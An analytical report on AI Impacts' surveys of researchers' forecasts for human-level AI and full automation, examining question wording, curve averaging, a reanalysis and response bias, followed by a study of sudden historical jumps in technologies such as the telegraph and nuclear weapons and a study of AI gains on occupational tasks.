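Respondents also say whether progress in the area of AI where they have worked longest was faster in the first or the second half of their time in it. Most choose the second half: 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. The shares who choose the first half are 10%, 18% and 17%. (The original 2017 paper gives 65% and 11% for 2016.) Grace and colleagues take this as a sign that progress has accelerated. It is some evidence, but recent advances are easier to remember than old ones, and people who stay in a field may be those whose area is doing well. Curiously, the majority was largest in 2016, before language models persuaded so many people that progress had sped up.

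A related question yields another forecast. Respondents estimate how much of the distance to human-level performance their area has covered since they started working in it. If someone has worked in an area for t years and thinks that it has covered a fraction f of the distance, then progress at the same speed will cover the rest in

t × (1 − f) / f years.

A person with five years in the field who says 20% would have 20 years to go. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI when asked directly and far from the 93 years for full automation. The agreement with HLMI is less reassuring than it looks, because HLMI depends on the slowest area and 19 years is the figure for a typical one. The calculation also assumes that progress is steady, although most of the same respondents say it has sped up.

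Three more questions concern an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems do nearly all research, including the research that improves AI. Respondents read an argument that this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. AI Impacts reports the 2023 answers in full, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives the 2016 answers.

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2023 |
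|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 23% |

The share who thought the argument at least likely to be correct was 29% in both 2016 and 2023. Opinion about what would follow HLMI was almost unchanged over those seven years, even though the expected date of HLMI moved by 14 years. The official median for 2023 is "about even", but only narrowly, because 47% of respondents chose one of the two lowest categories.

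The other two questions ask respondents to suppose that HLMI exists. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty years. The median chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions was 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. The 2016 medians were the same, except that the last was 50%.

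These answers fit badly with the dates for full automation. Someone who expected HLMI in 2047 and agreed with the median answer would think it more likely than not that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession by 2077. Respondents asked about full automation put a much weaker condition, machines that are merely better and cheaper, at 2116. Different people answered the two questions, but the questions were assigned at random, so a real difference of opinion between the groups is an unlikely explanation.

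Respondents disagree about whether faster progress would be welcome. When asked in 2023 which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38% chose a faster pace, 27% the current pace and 35% a slower one. Portfolio reports 34%, 29% and 34% for the 2024 round, with the share choosing "much slower" up from 5% to 9%.

In the 2023 round, 61% of respondents to one question thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. The AI Impacts wiki lists "very unlikely" at 5%, while the journal paper lists it at 26%. The wiki's percentages add up to only 80.

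The researchers' median probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome from HLMI, such as human extinction, was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The median answer to a broader question, about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, was 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, when the mean was about 18%, according to Portfolio and SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

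### The December 2024 round

For the latest round, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023. Portfolio reports that 2,052 replied and the team removed nearly a quarter of them because the invitations had reached the wrong people. That left 1,580. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the 2023 round had almost 1,200 more respondents.

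AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, 21 months after the respondents answered, and companies had released many new systems in between. If the HLMI date had kept moving at its 2023 to 2024 pace, it would now be in the mid-2030s. This extrapolates from only two points, but it shows how much the delay could matter when opinion is changing this quickly.

The sample also probably has too few people from the companies that build the most advanced systems. These companies have published less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds researchers to invite, and it does not invite those who publish nothing there. Including more of these companies' employees would probably make the forecast dates earlier. Portfolio notes that the median member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a separate group of forecasters, expects far less progress than the heads of the leading AI laboratories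 do, and employees may lean towards their employers' view. Employees see unreleased systems before anyone else, but their careers and often their money depend on fast progress, so it is hard to say whether including more of them would make the survey more accurate.

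## How far the survey dates depend on wording, averaging and who replies

### Tasks and occupations

In the 2023 survey, the 50% date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years. The two dates are hard to reconcile, because an occupation is either one complicated task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation, or nearly every one. Grace and colleagues make this point and say they do not know what causes the gap. In the 2024 round the gap was 56 years, and according to Portfolio the survey team was still unsure of the cause.

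Relative to the wait for HLMI, the expected wait for full automation has grown. Researchers expected full automation to take 2.7 times as long as HLMI in 2016, 3.7 times in 2022, 3.9 times in 2023 and 4.1 times in 2024. The gap in years has narrowed from 104 in 2022 because both waits have become shorter.

The gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation is present in the raw answers, before any averaging. Adamczewski (2024) reports these answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data for AI Impacts. Respondents who said when the chance would reach 50% gave a median of 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for full automation. Those who estimated the probability within 20 years gave a median of 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation.

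Both questions told respondents to ignore adoption. Sarma and colleagues misread them when they attribute the later dates for full automation to the need for economic deployment as well as capability. Some respondents may have considered adoption anyway, since an occupation brings employers and customers to mind more readily than a task does.

Grace and colleagues mention two differences between the questions that might matter. The first is that only the HLMI question rules out major disruption to science, so respondents to the other question could allow for wars and collapses. This difference cannot explain much of the gap. If we take the median answers at face value and assume that a disruption would stop AI for good, a respondent would have to put the chance of such a disruption at 93% to get from a 30% chance within 20 years down to 2%, and surely few AI researchers would put it that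 high.

The other difference, that questions about single occupations come before the one about full automation, is a more promising explanation. When asked for a job that would be among the last to be automated, many respondents named work close to their own. The largest group of suggestions (91) was in computer and mathematical occupations, followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for automating all jobs.

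The other 2023 forecasts suggest that HLMI respondents had not gone through a similar exercise. The combined 50% date for HLMI was earlier than the dates for automating surgeons and AI researchers and for solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, even though HLMI requires machines to do every task, including solving such a problem. People who read "every task" may imagine a generally very capable system without considering the hardest task. The discrepancy doesn't show which date is better, since thinking about surgeons first might correct a hasty answer or might make people dwell too much on whatever seems hardest today.

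### Naming a year or naming a probability

Half the respondents name years for given probabilities (the fixed-probabilities framing), and half give probabilities for given periods (the fixed-years framing). Both kinds of answer are points on the same curve, so they should lead to the same dates.

The survey dates depend on how the question is worded. In 2023, respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for the number of years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years away. Those who were given fixed numbers of years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Respondents were assigned at random, with more than 800 in each group, so a real difference of opinion between the groups is very unlikely. The fixed-years wording also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

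Adamczewski shows how wording affected forecasts about automating the work of retail salespeople. When respondents were asked for the year in which automation would become 50% likely, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier. When other respondents were asked how likely it was that automation would be possible by 2043, the median answer was only 50%.

Grace and colleagues report the effect without explaining it. Respondents may take the periods listed in the questionnaire as a hint about how long such things take, or they may be more willing to write down a near year than a high probability. Neither framing is obviously right, and the published figure of 24 years combines the two.

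Question wording affects the comparison between survey rounds less than it affects the dates themselves, because the team uses both framings every time and a constant bias would largely cancel out. Even the slower group's 2023 forecast of 34 years was shorter than the combined forecast in 2022, so researchers' timelines really had shortened.

### From three answers to one curve

Before the analysis in 2023, the team removed about 8% of the answers to the timing questions, mostly because they were incomplete or because the probabilities fell over time, which is impossible. If someone wrote "2033" instead of a number of years, the team changed it to 10. It recorded "never" as 100 million years.

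Next, the team fits a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a family of smooth curves for waiting times, with density

f(t) = t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) × θ^k)

where t is the number of years from now, k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it in time, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The area under the density up to year t is the probability that the milestone has arrived by then. Software picks the k and θ that minimise the sum of squared differences between these probabilities and the ones the respondent gave. Take a respondent who gives the median HLMI answers, with a 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 years gives 10%, 50% and 88% at those points, which is a good fit.

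Finally, the team averages the curves vertically. For each year, it takes the mean of everyone's probability that the milestone has arrived.

When k = 1, the gamma curve is exponential, and a respondent whose 50% date is m years away gives a probability of 1 − 2^(−t/m) that the milestone arrives within t years. Suppose three such respondents have 50% dates 5, 20 and 100 years away.

| | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
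|---|---|---|---|
| Early respondent | 0.8 | 5 | 17 |
| Middle respondent | 3 | 20 | 66 |
| Late respondent | 15 | 100 | 332 |
| Average of the three curves | 1.8 | 18 | 175 |

The three respondents put the probability within 18 years at 92%, 46% and 12%, which averages to 50%. The middle respondent reaches 50% at close to the same date. But the average reaches 10% sooner than the middle respondent does, because the early respondent raises it, and it takes more than twice as long to reach 90%. By year 175 the first two respondents are practically certain, but the average is only 90% because the late respondent is still at 70%.

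If the late respondent had said 1,000 years instead of 100, the 50% date of the average would move only from 18 to 22 years, but the 90% date would move from 175 to about 1,740. Averaging the three 50% dates directly would be far worse, giving 42 years in the first case and 342 in the second.

The same happens in the real data. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the mean number of years to a 50% chance of full automation is 784,000, because a few people answered "never" or something like it. Averaging probabilities limits the effect of such answers, since one person's curve can't go below zero. Grace and colleagues found that the size of the number they used for "never" made no difference.

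However, the early part of the average curve can depend on a minority of respondents. At least half the fixed-years respondents gave full automation no chance within ten years, but the mean was 6%. Within twenty years, the median was 2% and the mean 12%. So the published curve's 10% chance of full automation by 2037 is not necessarily a typical researcher's estimate. In the other framing, the median respondent put a 10% chance 40 years away. The minority matters less for HLMI, though the mean chance within ten years (18%) was nearly twice the median (10%).

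### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski re-examined these choices one at a time, starting with the curves. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot in general pass through three points, and sometimes it misses badly. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. That changes the odds from 9 to 1 to roughly 7,000 to 1. The squared-error rule is partly to blame, because it treats a miss of five percentage points at 99% the same as one at 50%, even though the miss at 99% is a much larger change of belief. He informally estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

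Adamczewski tried fitting the curves with a different rule (log loss, which penalises large errors near 0% and 100% much more heavily). He also tried other standard families of curves and his own flexible curves, which pass through all three points exactly. None of these changes made much difference to the combined forecast. He says he doesn't fully understand why, although most of the original fits were acceptable. His flexible curves are proprietary, which would be a concern if the result depended on them.

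The method of combining the curves matters much more. Adamczewski compared the mean with the median, which takes the middle respondent's probability for each year. In the three-person example, the median is the middle respondent's curve, with dates of 3, 20 and 66 years. In the survey, the median curve for HLMI, full automation and all four occupations also starts below the mean and later overtakes it, so it rises over a shorter period.

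Adamczewski also considered the geometric mean of odds, which some forecasters recommend and which gives more weight to extreme answers. For two forecasts of 1% and 10%, it gives 3.2%, while the ordinary mean gives 5.5%. If the first forecast drops to 0.1%, the geometric method falls to 1.0%, while the ordinary mean hardly changes. The geometric method doesn't work when anyone answers exactly 0% or 100%, as many respondents did, so Adamczewski capped extreme answers. He found that raising every answer below 10% to 10% and lowering every answer above 90% to 90% makes the geometric method roughly match the ordinary mean. He thinks those caps discard too much, since the survey includes questions about the dates at 10% and 90% probability.

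His last change was to pool the HLMI and full automation answers, giving the two questions equal weight.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, published method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, published method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His 2110 for full automation is a recalculation; the published date is 2116.)

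The 26-year shift from 2047 to 2073 comes almost entirely from pooling the two questions. When Adamczewski applies his preferred method to each question separately, he gets 50% dates very similar to the published ones. The change in the 80% date comes from using the median. The pooled 80% date is earlier than the published method's 80% date for either question, and pooling alone could not produce that.

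A LessWrong post about the reanalysis is titled *experts ai timelines are longer than you have been told*. The title is fair to readers who had heard only the HLMI date, as many probably had. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for either milestone. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave dates for both HLMI and full automation. The reanalysis used the same answers that had produced the 2047 date, so the longer timelines don't reflect a change in opinion. A different weighting of the two questions would have given a different pooled date.

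Adamczewski argues for pooling the two dates because people will remember a single number anyway, and publishing two lets everyone pick the one they like. He also notes that the original analysis already pools the two framings, which differ by a factor of two. He has only moderate confidence in this change. His argument is reasonable, but the pooled date of 2073 doesn't answer any question that respondents were asked, and it hides the gap between the two dates, which is the most puzzling result in the survey. Portfolio's report on the 2024 round gives the two dates separately.

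He has "very low" confidence that the median is better than the mean. The median is a particular problem for full automation, because the answers for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%. A few people changing their answers can move the median from one cluster to the other, so it can make a divided field look confident.

Adamczewski is most confident about showing how much respondents differ. The middle half of the pooled curves runs from a 1% to a 60% chance by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103, though some of that spread comes from the framings rather than disagreement. The narrow band around the average in the published charts shows how precisely the survey has measured that average, but a casual reader could easily mistake it for the range of opinion. For a short summary, he recommends giving two points, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, instead of a single year.

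The reanalysis also made the calculations much easier to check. The earlier ones relied on notebooks that someone had to run by hand in an undocumented order. The new code, announced in AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, is open source, and AI Impacts plans to use it for later rounds.

### Who replies

About 85% of the people who received an invitation in 2023 did not take part. Critics suspect that those who did were unusually interested in advanced AI or worried about it. The invitation was vague, but it named the organisers and linked to earlier surveys, so a curious recipient could work out what the survey would ask about. Critics also object that AI researchers have no training in forecasting and no valid basis for predicting technology decades ahead.

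In October 2025, Grace replied in the AI Impacts FAQ, arguing that a 15% response rate is normal. Hamilton's analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but suggested about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. A recent survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a 4% response rate. These comparisons show that Grace's survey was competently run by the standards of its kind, but they don't show what the other 85% of invitees think.

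She has a much better answer to the claim that sceptics gave up partway through. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, and the medians would hardly move even if the other 5% all held the same extreme view. The argument is weaker for the 2022 round, in which only 73% finished. It also hardly applies to people who left before answering anything. In 2023 there were 492 of them, 15% of everyone who opened the survey.

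The survey team looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the overall rate, and people in Asia at 84% of it.

Most of these characteristics had no statistically significant association with the HLMI date, though some of the groups were small. Region was an exception, as respondents who took their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. They made up about 39% of the respondents whose region is known. If they had replied at the same rate as others, their share would have been roughly 46%, and the average date would have been about a year earlier. That shift is much smaller than the effects of wording, and in the opposite direction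 from the one critics worry about.

Opinions about AI may affect who replies, even among people of the same age, country and citation count. Grace accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, but she thinks there are too few of them to matter, because only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. She also knows of a few people who refused because of their views. In 2024 the team invited non-respondents to give their reasons. Only 12 did so, too few to estimate how common any reason is, and two of them mentioned consequences they expected from this kind of research.

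Her strongest evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about those social impacts. They are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about AI, yet their median probability of human extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. This is good evidence that activists did not produce the 5%, but it is not evidence about the dates. Researchers who aren't worried about extinction may still have replied because they find rapid progress exciting, and such people might well expect HLMI sooner.

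Grace largely concedes the objection about forecasting skill. She lists the inconsistency of experts' predictions first among the survey's weaknesses and calls the forecasts rough estimates. She defends the survey by arguing that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. This justifies running the survey but gives little reason to trust any particular year.

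Grace and colleagues add that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate even when most of the guesses are poor. This works when the errors differ from person to person and cancel out. Errors from wording push a whole group the same way, so they do not cancel out, and surveying more researchers would not remove them.

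## Sudden jumps in the history of other technologies

Anyone who forecasts AI by extending a trend line assumes that progress will not suddenly jump far ahead of the line. From 2015 to 2020, AI Impacts studied how often other technologies had made such jumps, and in what circumstances. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) points out that advanced AI would be more likely to arrive sooner than predicted, and to shift power abruptly, if it came about through such a jump.

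### Measuring a jump

The project collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have made sudden jumps. Some came from people who answered its bounty or its questions on Facebook and Quora, and others came from searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the team never finished investigating about fifty of them.

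For each case, the researchers chose a metric they could find data for, such as the pounds of cotton one worker could gin in a day. They excluded metrics constructed to contain a jump. Their example is weekly seltzer deliveries from one grocery store to Grace's street, around the time her household discovered that the store was the cheapest.

For each new record, a researcher decided whether earlier progress looked linear or exponential, and over what period. The past rate is the average between the first and last points of that period. The size of the jump is the number of years the new progress would have taken at the past rate, minus the years since the previous record. If a metric rises from m₀ to m₁ in Δt years, the size is

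(m₁ − m₀) / r − Δt

when the metric had been growing by r units a year, and

ln(m₁/m₀) / ln(1 + g) − Δt

when it had been growing by a fraction g each year.

Suppose a metric jumps from 100 to 800. If it had been growing by 2 units a year, the jump equals 700/2 = 350 years of progress. If it had been growing by 2% a year, the jump equals ln 8 / ln 1.02, or about 105 years. Both trends rise by about 2 units a year near 100, so they are hard to tell apart from recent data, but the linear trend makes the jump more than three times as large in years. With growth of 8% a year, the jump equals only about 27 years.

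AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress and large if it equals at least a hundred. It calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judges that it clearly breaks with an established trend. A test like this is necessary because a new data point can easily fall far from a line drawn through a few scattered ones, but the result depends on one person's judgment.

### Ten large jumps

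The final version of the study covers 38 trends in about 21 areas. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) begins with 37 trends and ends with 38. AI Impacts found 88 substantial jumps in 20 of the trends. One event can cause jumps in several trends, so the number of events, 63, is more informative. Ten events produced a robust jump of more than a century in at least one metric. Another five produced robust jumps of ten to a hundred years, and the remaining 48 departed from trends too unclear for the departure to mean much.

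| Year | Event | Metric | Before | After | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Tallest structure | 13 m | 62.5 m | about 8,500 |
| 1858 | SS *Great Eastern* | Ship displacement | 6,065 tons | 32,160 tons | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 14 knots | 455 knots | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Same | 455 knots | about 35,000 knots | 1,335 |
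| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude of a man-made object | 17 km | 42 km | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 26 knots | 106 knots | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | 1,850 ft | 3,501 ft | about 130 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive energy per weight (TNT = 1) | 1.85 | 4,500 | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 288 knots | about 10,000 knots | about 500 |
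| 1987 | YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a ceramic | Warmest superconductor | 35 K | 93 K | 140 |

Some of these are less secure than the word "robust" suggests. AI Impacts had no long record of the largest ships, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's. The navy's ships had been growing faster than exponentially, roughly along a hyperbola, and extrapolating that curve shrinks the jump from 400 years to 11 or 13. There are also small errors, such as Grace's figure of about one mile for the altitude record before the Paris Gun, when AI Impacts' own table lists a balloon at 7,280 metres in 1803. She expected such errors, and wrote that she would be surprised if further checking added or removed more than three of the ten events.

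Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contain a large robust jump. On average, such jumps make up 1.4% of the new data points in a trend and 14% of its total progress. Grace concluded that large jumps are more common than she had thought, partly because the team kept finding them where it had not been looking.

### The transatlantic telegraph

Until 1858, a message could cross the Atlantic only as fast as a ship, which took over a week. The first telegraph cable was barely usable. *When Information Flows Became Fast* (Conversable Economist, 2018) reports that Queen Victoria's 98-word message took 16 hours to send, partly because the weak signals needed repeating. An engineer raised the voltage, which destroyed the insulation after only 400 messages. A lasting link came in July 1866.

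AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* measures speed using a 140-character message, a length the researchers admit is somewhat arbitrary. At the rate of the Queen's message, it would take about four hours to send. But Grace calculates that a ship would have been faster for messages over about 1,400 words, so there was no jump for long messages. The speed for short messages is also uncertain, since President Buchanan's 149-word reply took only 10 hours, which is more than twice the Queen's rate.

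The speed record for ships had risen from 11 knots in 1841 to 14 in 1856. The 1858 cable was 2,085 years ahead of its time if that growth was linear and about 200 years ahead if it was exponential, so the jump is large either way. The 1866 cable is harder to assess because the past rate now includes the 1858 jump. It was a jump of 1,335 years if growth was linear and about 12 if it was exponential, but neither figure means much because a single point determines the slope. After eight years of sending letters by ship again, people would surely have thought the 1866 cable was the bigger change.

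AI Impacts expected the narrow metric to make a jump more likely, because counting only messages across the ocean excludes earlier technologies that worked on land, such as semaphore towers. It also used a broader measure, the amount of information that any telecommunications technology could carry multiplied by the distance, and found no jump equal to even ten years of progress between 1840 and 2015.

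### Nuclear weapons

In 1940, nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT for its weight. The best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by 1945, and 5 million times as powerful by 1960, according to *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015).

The earlier trend rises from about 0.5 for gunpowder in AD 800 to 1.85 in 1942, or 0.11% a year. At that rate, a further 2,400-fold increase would take about 6,800 years, while on a linear trend it would take 3.8 million. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* also fits an exponential trend that leaves out the early gunpowder, which gives more than 3,000 years. All three trends show a jump, but of different sizes.

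It does depend on the metric. AI Impacts compared what the same explosive energy cost, in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, around 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, around 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early nuclear bombs, cost of one more bomb | $16,800 |
| Early nuclear bombs, including development | $111,000 |
| US plan for 3,000 weapons, 2013 | $400 |

The first nuclear weapons were no cheaper than TNT on these figures. But the comparison is biased against nuclear weapons, because the conventional prices cover only the explosive and not the rest of the bomb. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* instead compares the cost per person killed. It estimates that the wartime bombs, including development costs, would have been competitive with firebombing, and that nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper by 1950. Even this may have been a rapid improvement,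 but we would need a longer record of prices to tell how many years of progress it represented.

AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests, as a possible explanation, that progress is smoother on the metrics people care about most, because people search hard for improvements to those and usually find many small ones. The bomb fits this explanation, since military planners cared more about cost than about energy per weight, but it is a single case.

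The bomb also followed a sudden increase in spending. Physicists began to think nuclear weapons were plausible around 1939, and within a few years the United States had spent roughly 1% of a year's GDP on them. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that the prospect of a jump may have attracted the money, rather than the money causing the jump. A government has no reason to spend a little each year on a weapon that won't work at all until it has spent an enormous sum.

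### Penicillin

Syphilis killed about 17,500 Americans a year in the mid-1920s. *Trends in Deaths due to Syphilis, United States, 1968-2015* (Peterman and Kidd, 2019) reports 586 deaths in 1968 and between 24 and 46 a year from 1998 to 2015. Doctors generally credit penicillin with much of the decline, so the drug is a natural candidate for a sudden jump.

AI Impacts found no jump worth ten years or more of progress in the US death rate from syphilis between 1916 and 2015. The largest departure from the trend was a drop worth five years of progress around 1940, two years before there was enough American penicillin to treat ten people. Reported cases fell by about 80% over fifteen years, and the largest single-year change, in 1944, was worth four years of progress. But the data on cases begin in 1941, so there is almost no earlier trend to compare that change with.

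Syphilis can kill a patient decades after infection, so even a perfect cure introduced overnight would have reduced deaths only gradually. AI Impacts therefore looked at the treatment itself. The older drugs, arsenic and bismuth, cured over 90% of the patients who completed the course, a rate no worse than penicillin's. But the course took about a year and had serious toxic effects, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received a curative dose. Penicillin treatment took about eight days, and nearly all patients received a curative dose.

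AI Impacts' *Penicillin and syphilis* suggests that penicillin could have been worth at least thirty years of progress, measured by the share of all patients cured. According to the later case study, penicillin was probably not a large jump in the overall burden of treatment, because the arsenic drug salvarsan had already been a huge improvement on mercury in 1910. Nobody has the data to settle this. The lack of data is a problem for the idea that progress is smooth on what people care about most, since a patient presumably cared more about being cured without a year of poisonous injections than about the national death rate.

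### What the jumps had in common

Several of the ten events involved a threshold. Planes had been getting faster since 1903, but they could not compete for the transatlantic speed record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When they managed it in 1919, they were already four times as fast as the best liners. If the Wright brothers' first plane had been able to fly that far, its speed of 30 mph would have put it only about six years ahead of the trend for ships.

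Ballistic missiles are similar, since a missile has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all. Grace points out that someone who watched rocket speeds in the 1950s could have predicted this jump in transatlantic speed. A trend can therefore jump when a faster-improving technology overtakes another, even if neither has improved suddenly.

New science contributed to nuclear weapons and to the 1987 superconductor, which came a year after the discovery of a new class of ceramic superconductors. Physicists had thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 K. Something like eccentricity better explains other cases. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and Grace's best explanation for why the ship was built is that its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it would be good. The German army built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians, and accepted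 poor accuracy and a small shell in return for range. Such a weapon may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in rate, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 K a year before 1987 and by 5.7 K a year afterwards. Grace describes the link between jumps and rate changes as a quick observation that needs checking. If it is right, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect further fast progress rather than a return to the old trend. AI capability scores have risen faster since 2024, but progress can speed up without a jump.

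Jumps were most common in what AI Impacts calls product features, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 substantial jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The difference is partly due to double counting, because more than half of the 88 jumps come from ship sizes and structure heights, for which AI Impacts tracked several overlapping trends.

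The six measures of how well a product did its main job had no large jumps. The three measures of overall value had no substantial jumps, but Grace warns that overall value was particularly hard to measure. She found jumps in all ten of the trends that looked linear at some times and exponential at others, but in only about half of the 20 with a consistent shape. Some of the less robust jumps probably appear only because the curve fits the data badly.

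### From explosives to AI

AI Impacts offers the 32% figure only as a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in similar trends, because it deliberately looked for trends that were likely to contain them. The figure is therefore not a base rate for technology in general. The bound is also imperfect, because the team studied some trends for short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

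A second problem is that anyone who already knows of a jump can find a metric that shows it. Counting events and excluding contrived metrics prevents the worst of this, but the nuclear case shows how much choice remains among sensible metrics. A claim that AI will or will not jump therefore means little unless it specifies the metric.

The study measures jumps in years of progress at the previous rate, which also makes it poorly suited to a field that moves as fast as AI. For a quantity that grows by 1.7% a year, as the speed of Atlantic steamships did, a sudden increase of 18% is a ten-year jump. A quantity that doubles every 207 days would have to increase about 200,000-fold at once to count as a ten-year jump. An AI system two years ahead of such a trend could matter enormously but would not appear in the results.

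This weakens the evidence from the study's only two AI trends, neither of which had a substantial jump. Chess ratings followed such a smooth trend between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of it stands out. The other trend was the error rate in ImageNet, an image-labelling contest. The neural network AlexNet was a few years ahead of that trend in 2012, but there were only two years of earlier data, and a few years is a long time in such a fast-moving field.

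A commenter on the LessWrong post *observed patterns around major technological advancements* rejects the whole approach. The commenter argues that the laws of nature determined how powerful nuclear weapons would be, and that nobody could have predicted this by extrapolating the trend in earlier explosives, or would even have thought to try. The commenter concludes that we can learn nothing from history about something as unprecedented as general AI. Another commenter agrees that general AI is unprecedented but calls this conclusion "a pretty wild claim".

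The objection is right about the bomb but less convincing about the plane and the missile, where the relevant trends were visible in advance. The history is evidence against the claims that technologies never jump a century ahead and that important ones usually do, but it isn't enough to estimate the probability of such a jump in AI.

Another argument compares AI with a nuclear chain reaction, and Grace traces it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. Adding a little more material to a nuclear pile can turn it from inert to highly reactive, and an AI that improves itself might take off in a similar way. Grace points out that this effect is unrelated to the jump in explosive power, which happened because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. The 7,000-year figure therefore does not support the analogy.

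### Steady gains on work tasks

Researchers can now look for abrupt progress in AI directly. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT, distinguishes two patterns. In a "crashing wave", AI quickly goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at a narrow set of tasks. In a "rising tide", it improves gradually on many tasks at once.

The study used 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of what each occupation involves, with up to two concrete examples of each. Five language models from a pool of 41 attempted each example, and people with experience of the work rated the answers from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits. The study has over 60,000 ratings, and 60% of the answers passed.

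Mertens and colleagues then modelled the chance of success as

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β log₁₀ T))

where T is the time the task takes a person, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is strongly negative, AI nearly always succeeds at short tasks and nearly always fails at long ones, so an improvement shows up as a sudden gain for tasks near the boundary. They found a β of only −0.27. A task ten times as long lowers the success rate from 60% to about 53%. With the −1.08 they calculated from METR's data, which consist mostly of software and research tasks, it would fall to about 34%.

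Newer models outperformed older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks. The best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Separate estimates for each quarter fit the steady trend. If that trend continues, the best models will complete most of these tasks acceptably 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. Mertens and colleagues regard this as a fast scenario because growth in computing may slow.

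The steady gains in the quarterly figures are better evidence against jumps than the flat curve is. The curve shows that task length is a poor predictor of whether AI can do a task. If something else makes these tasks hard, AI could still master them in sudden waves that would not show up on a chart of task length. An average over thousands of tasks can also rise smoothly while AI goes abruptly from failing to succeeding at individual tasks at different times, so the people who do those tasks may still face sudden change.

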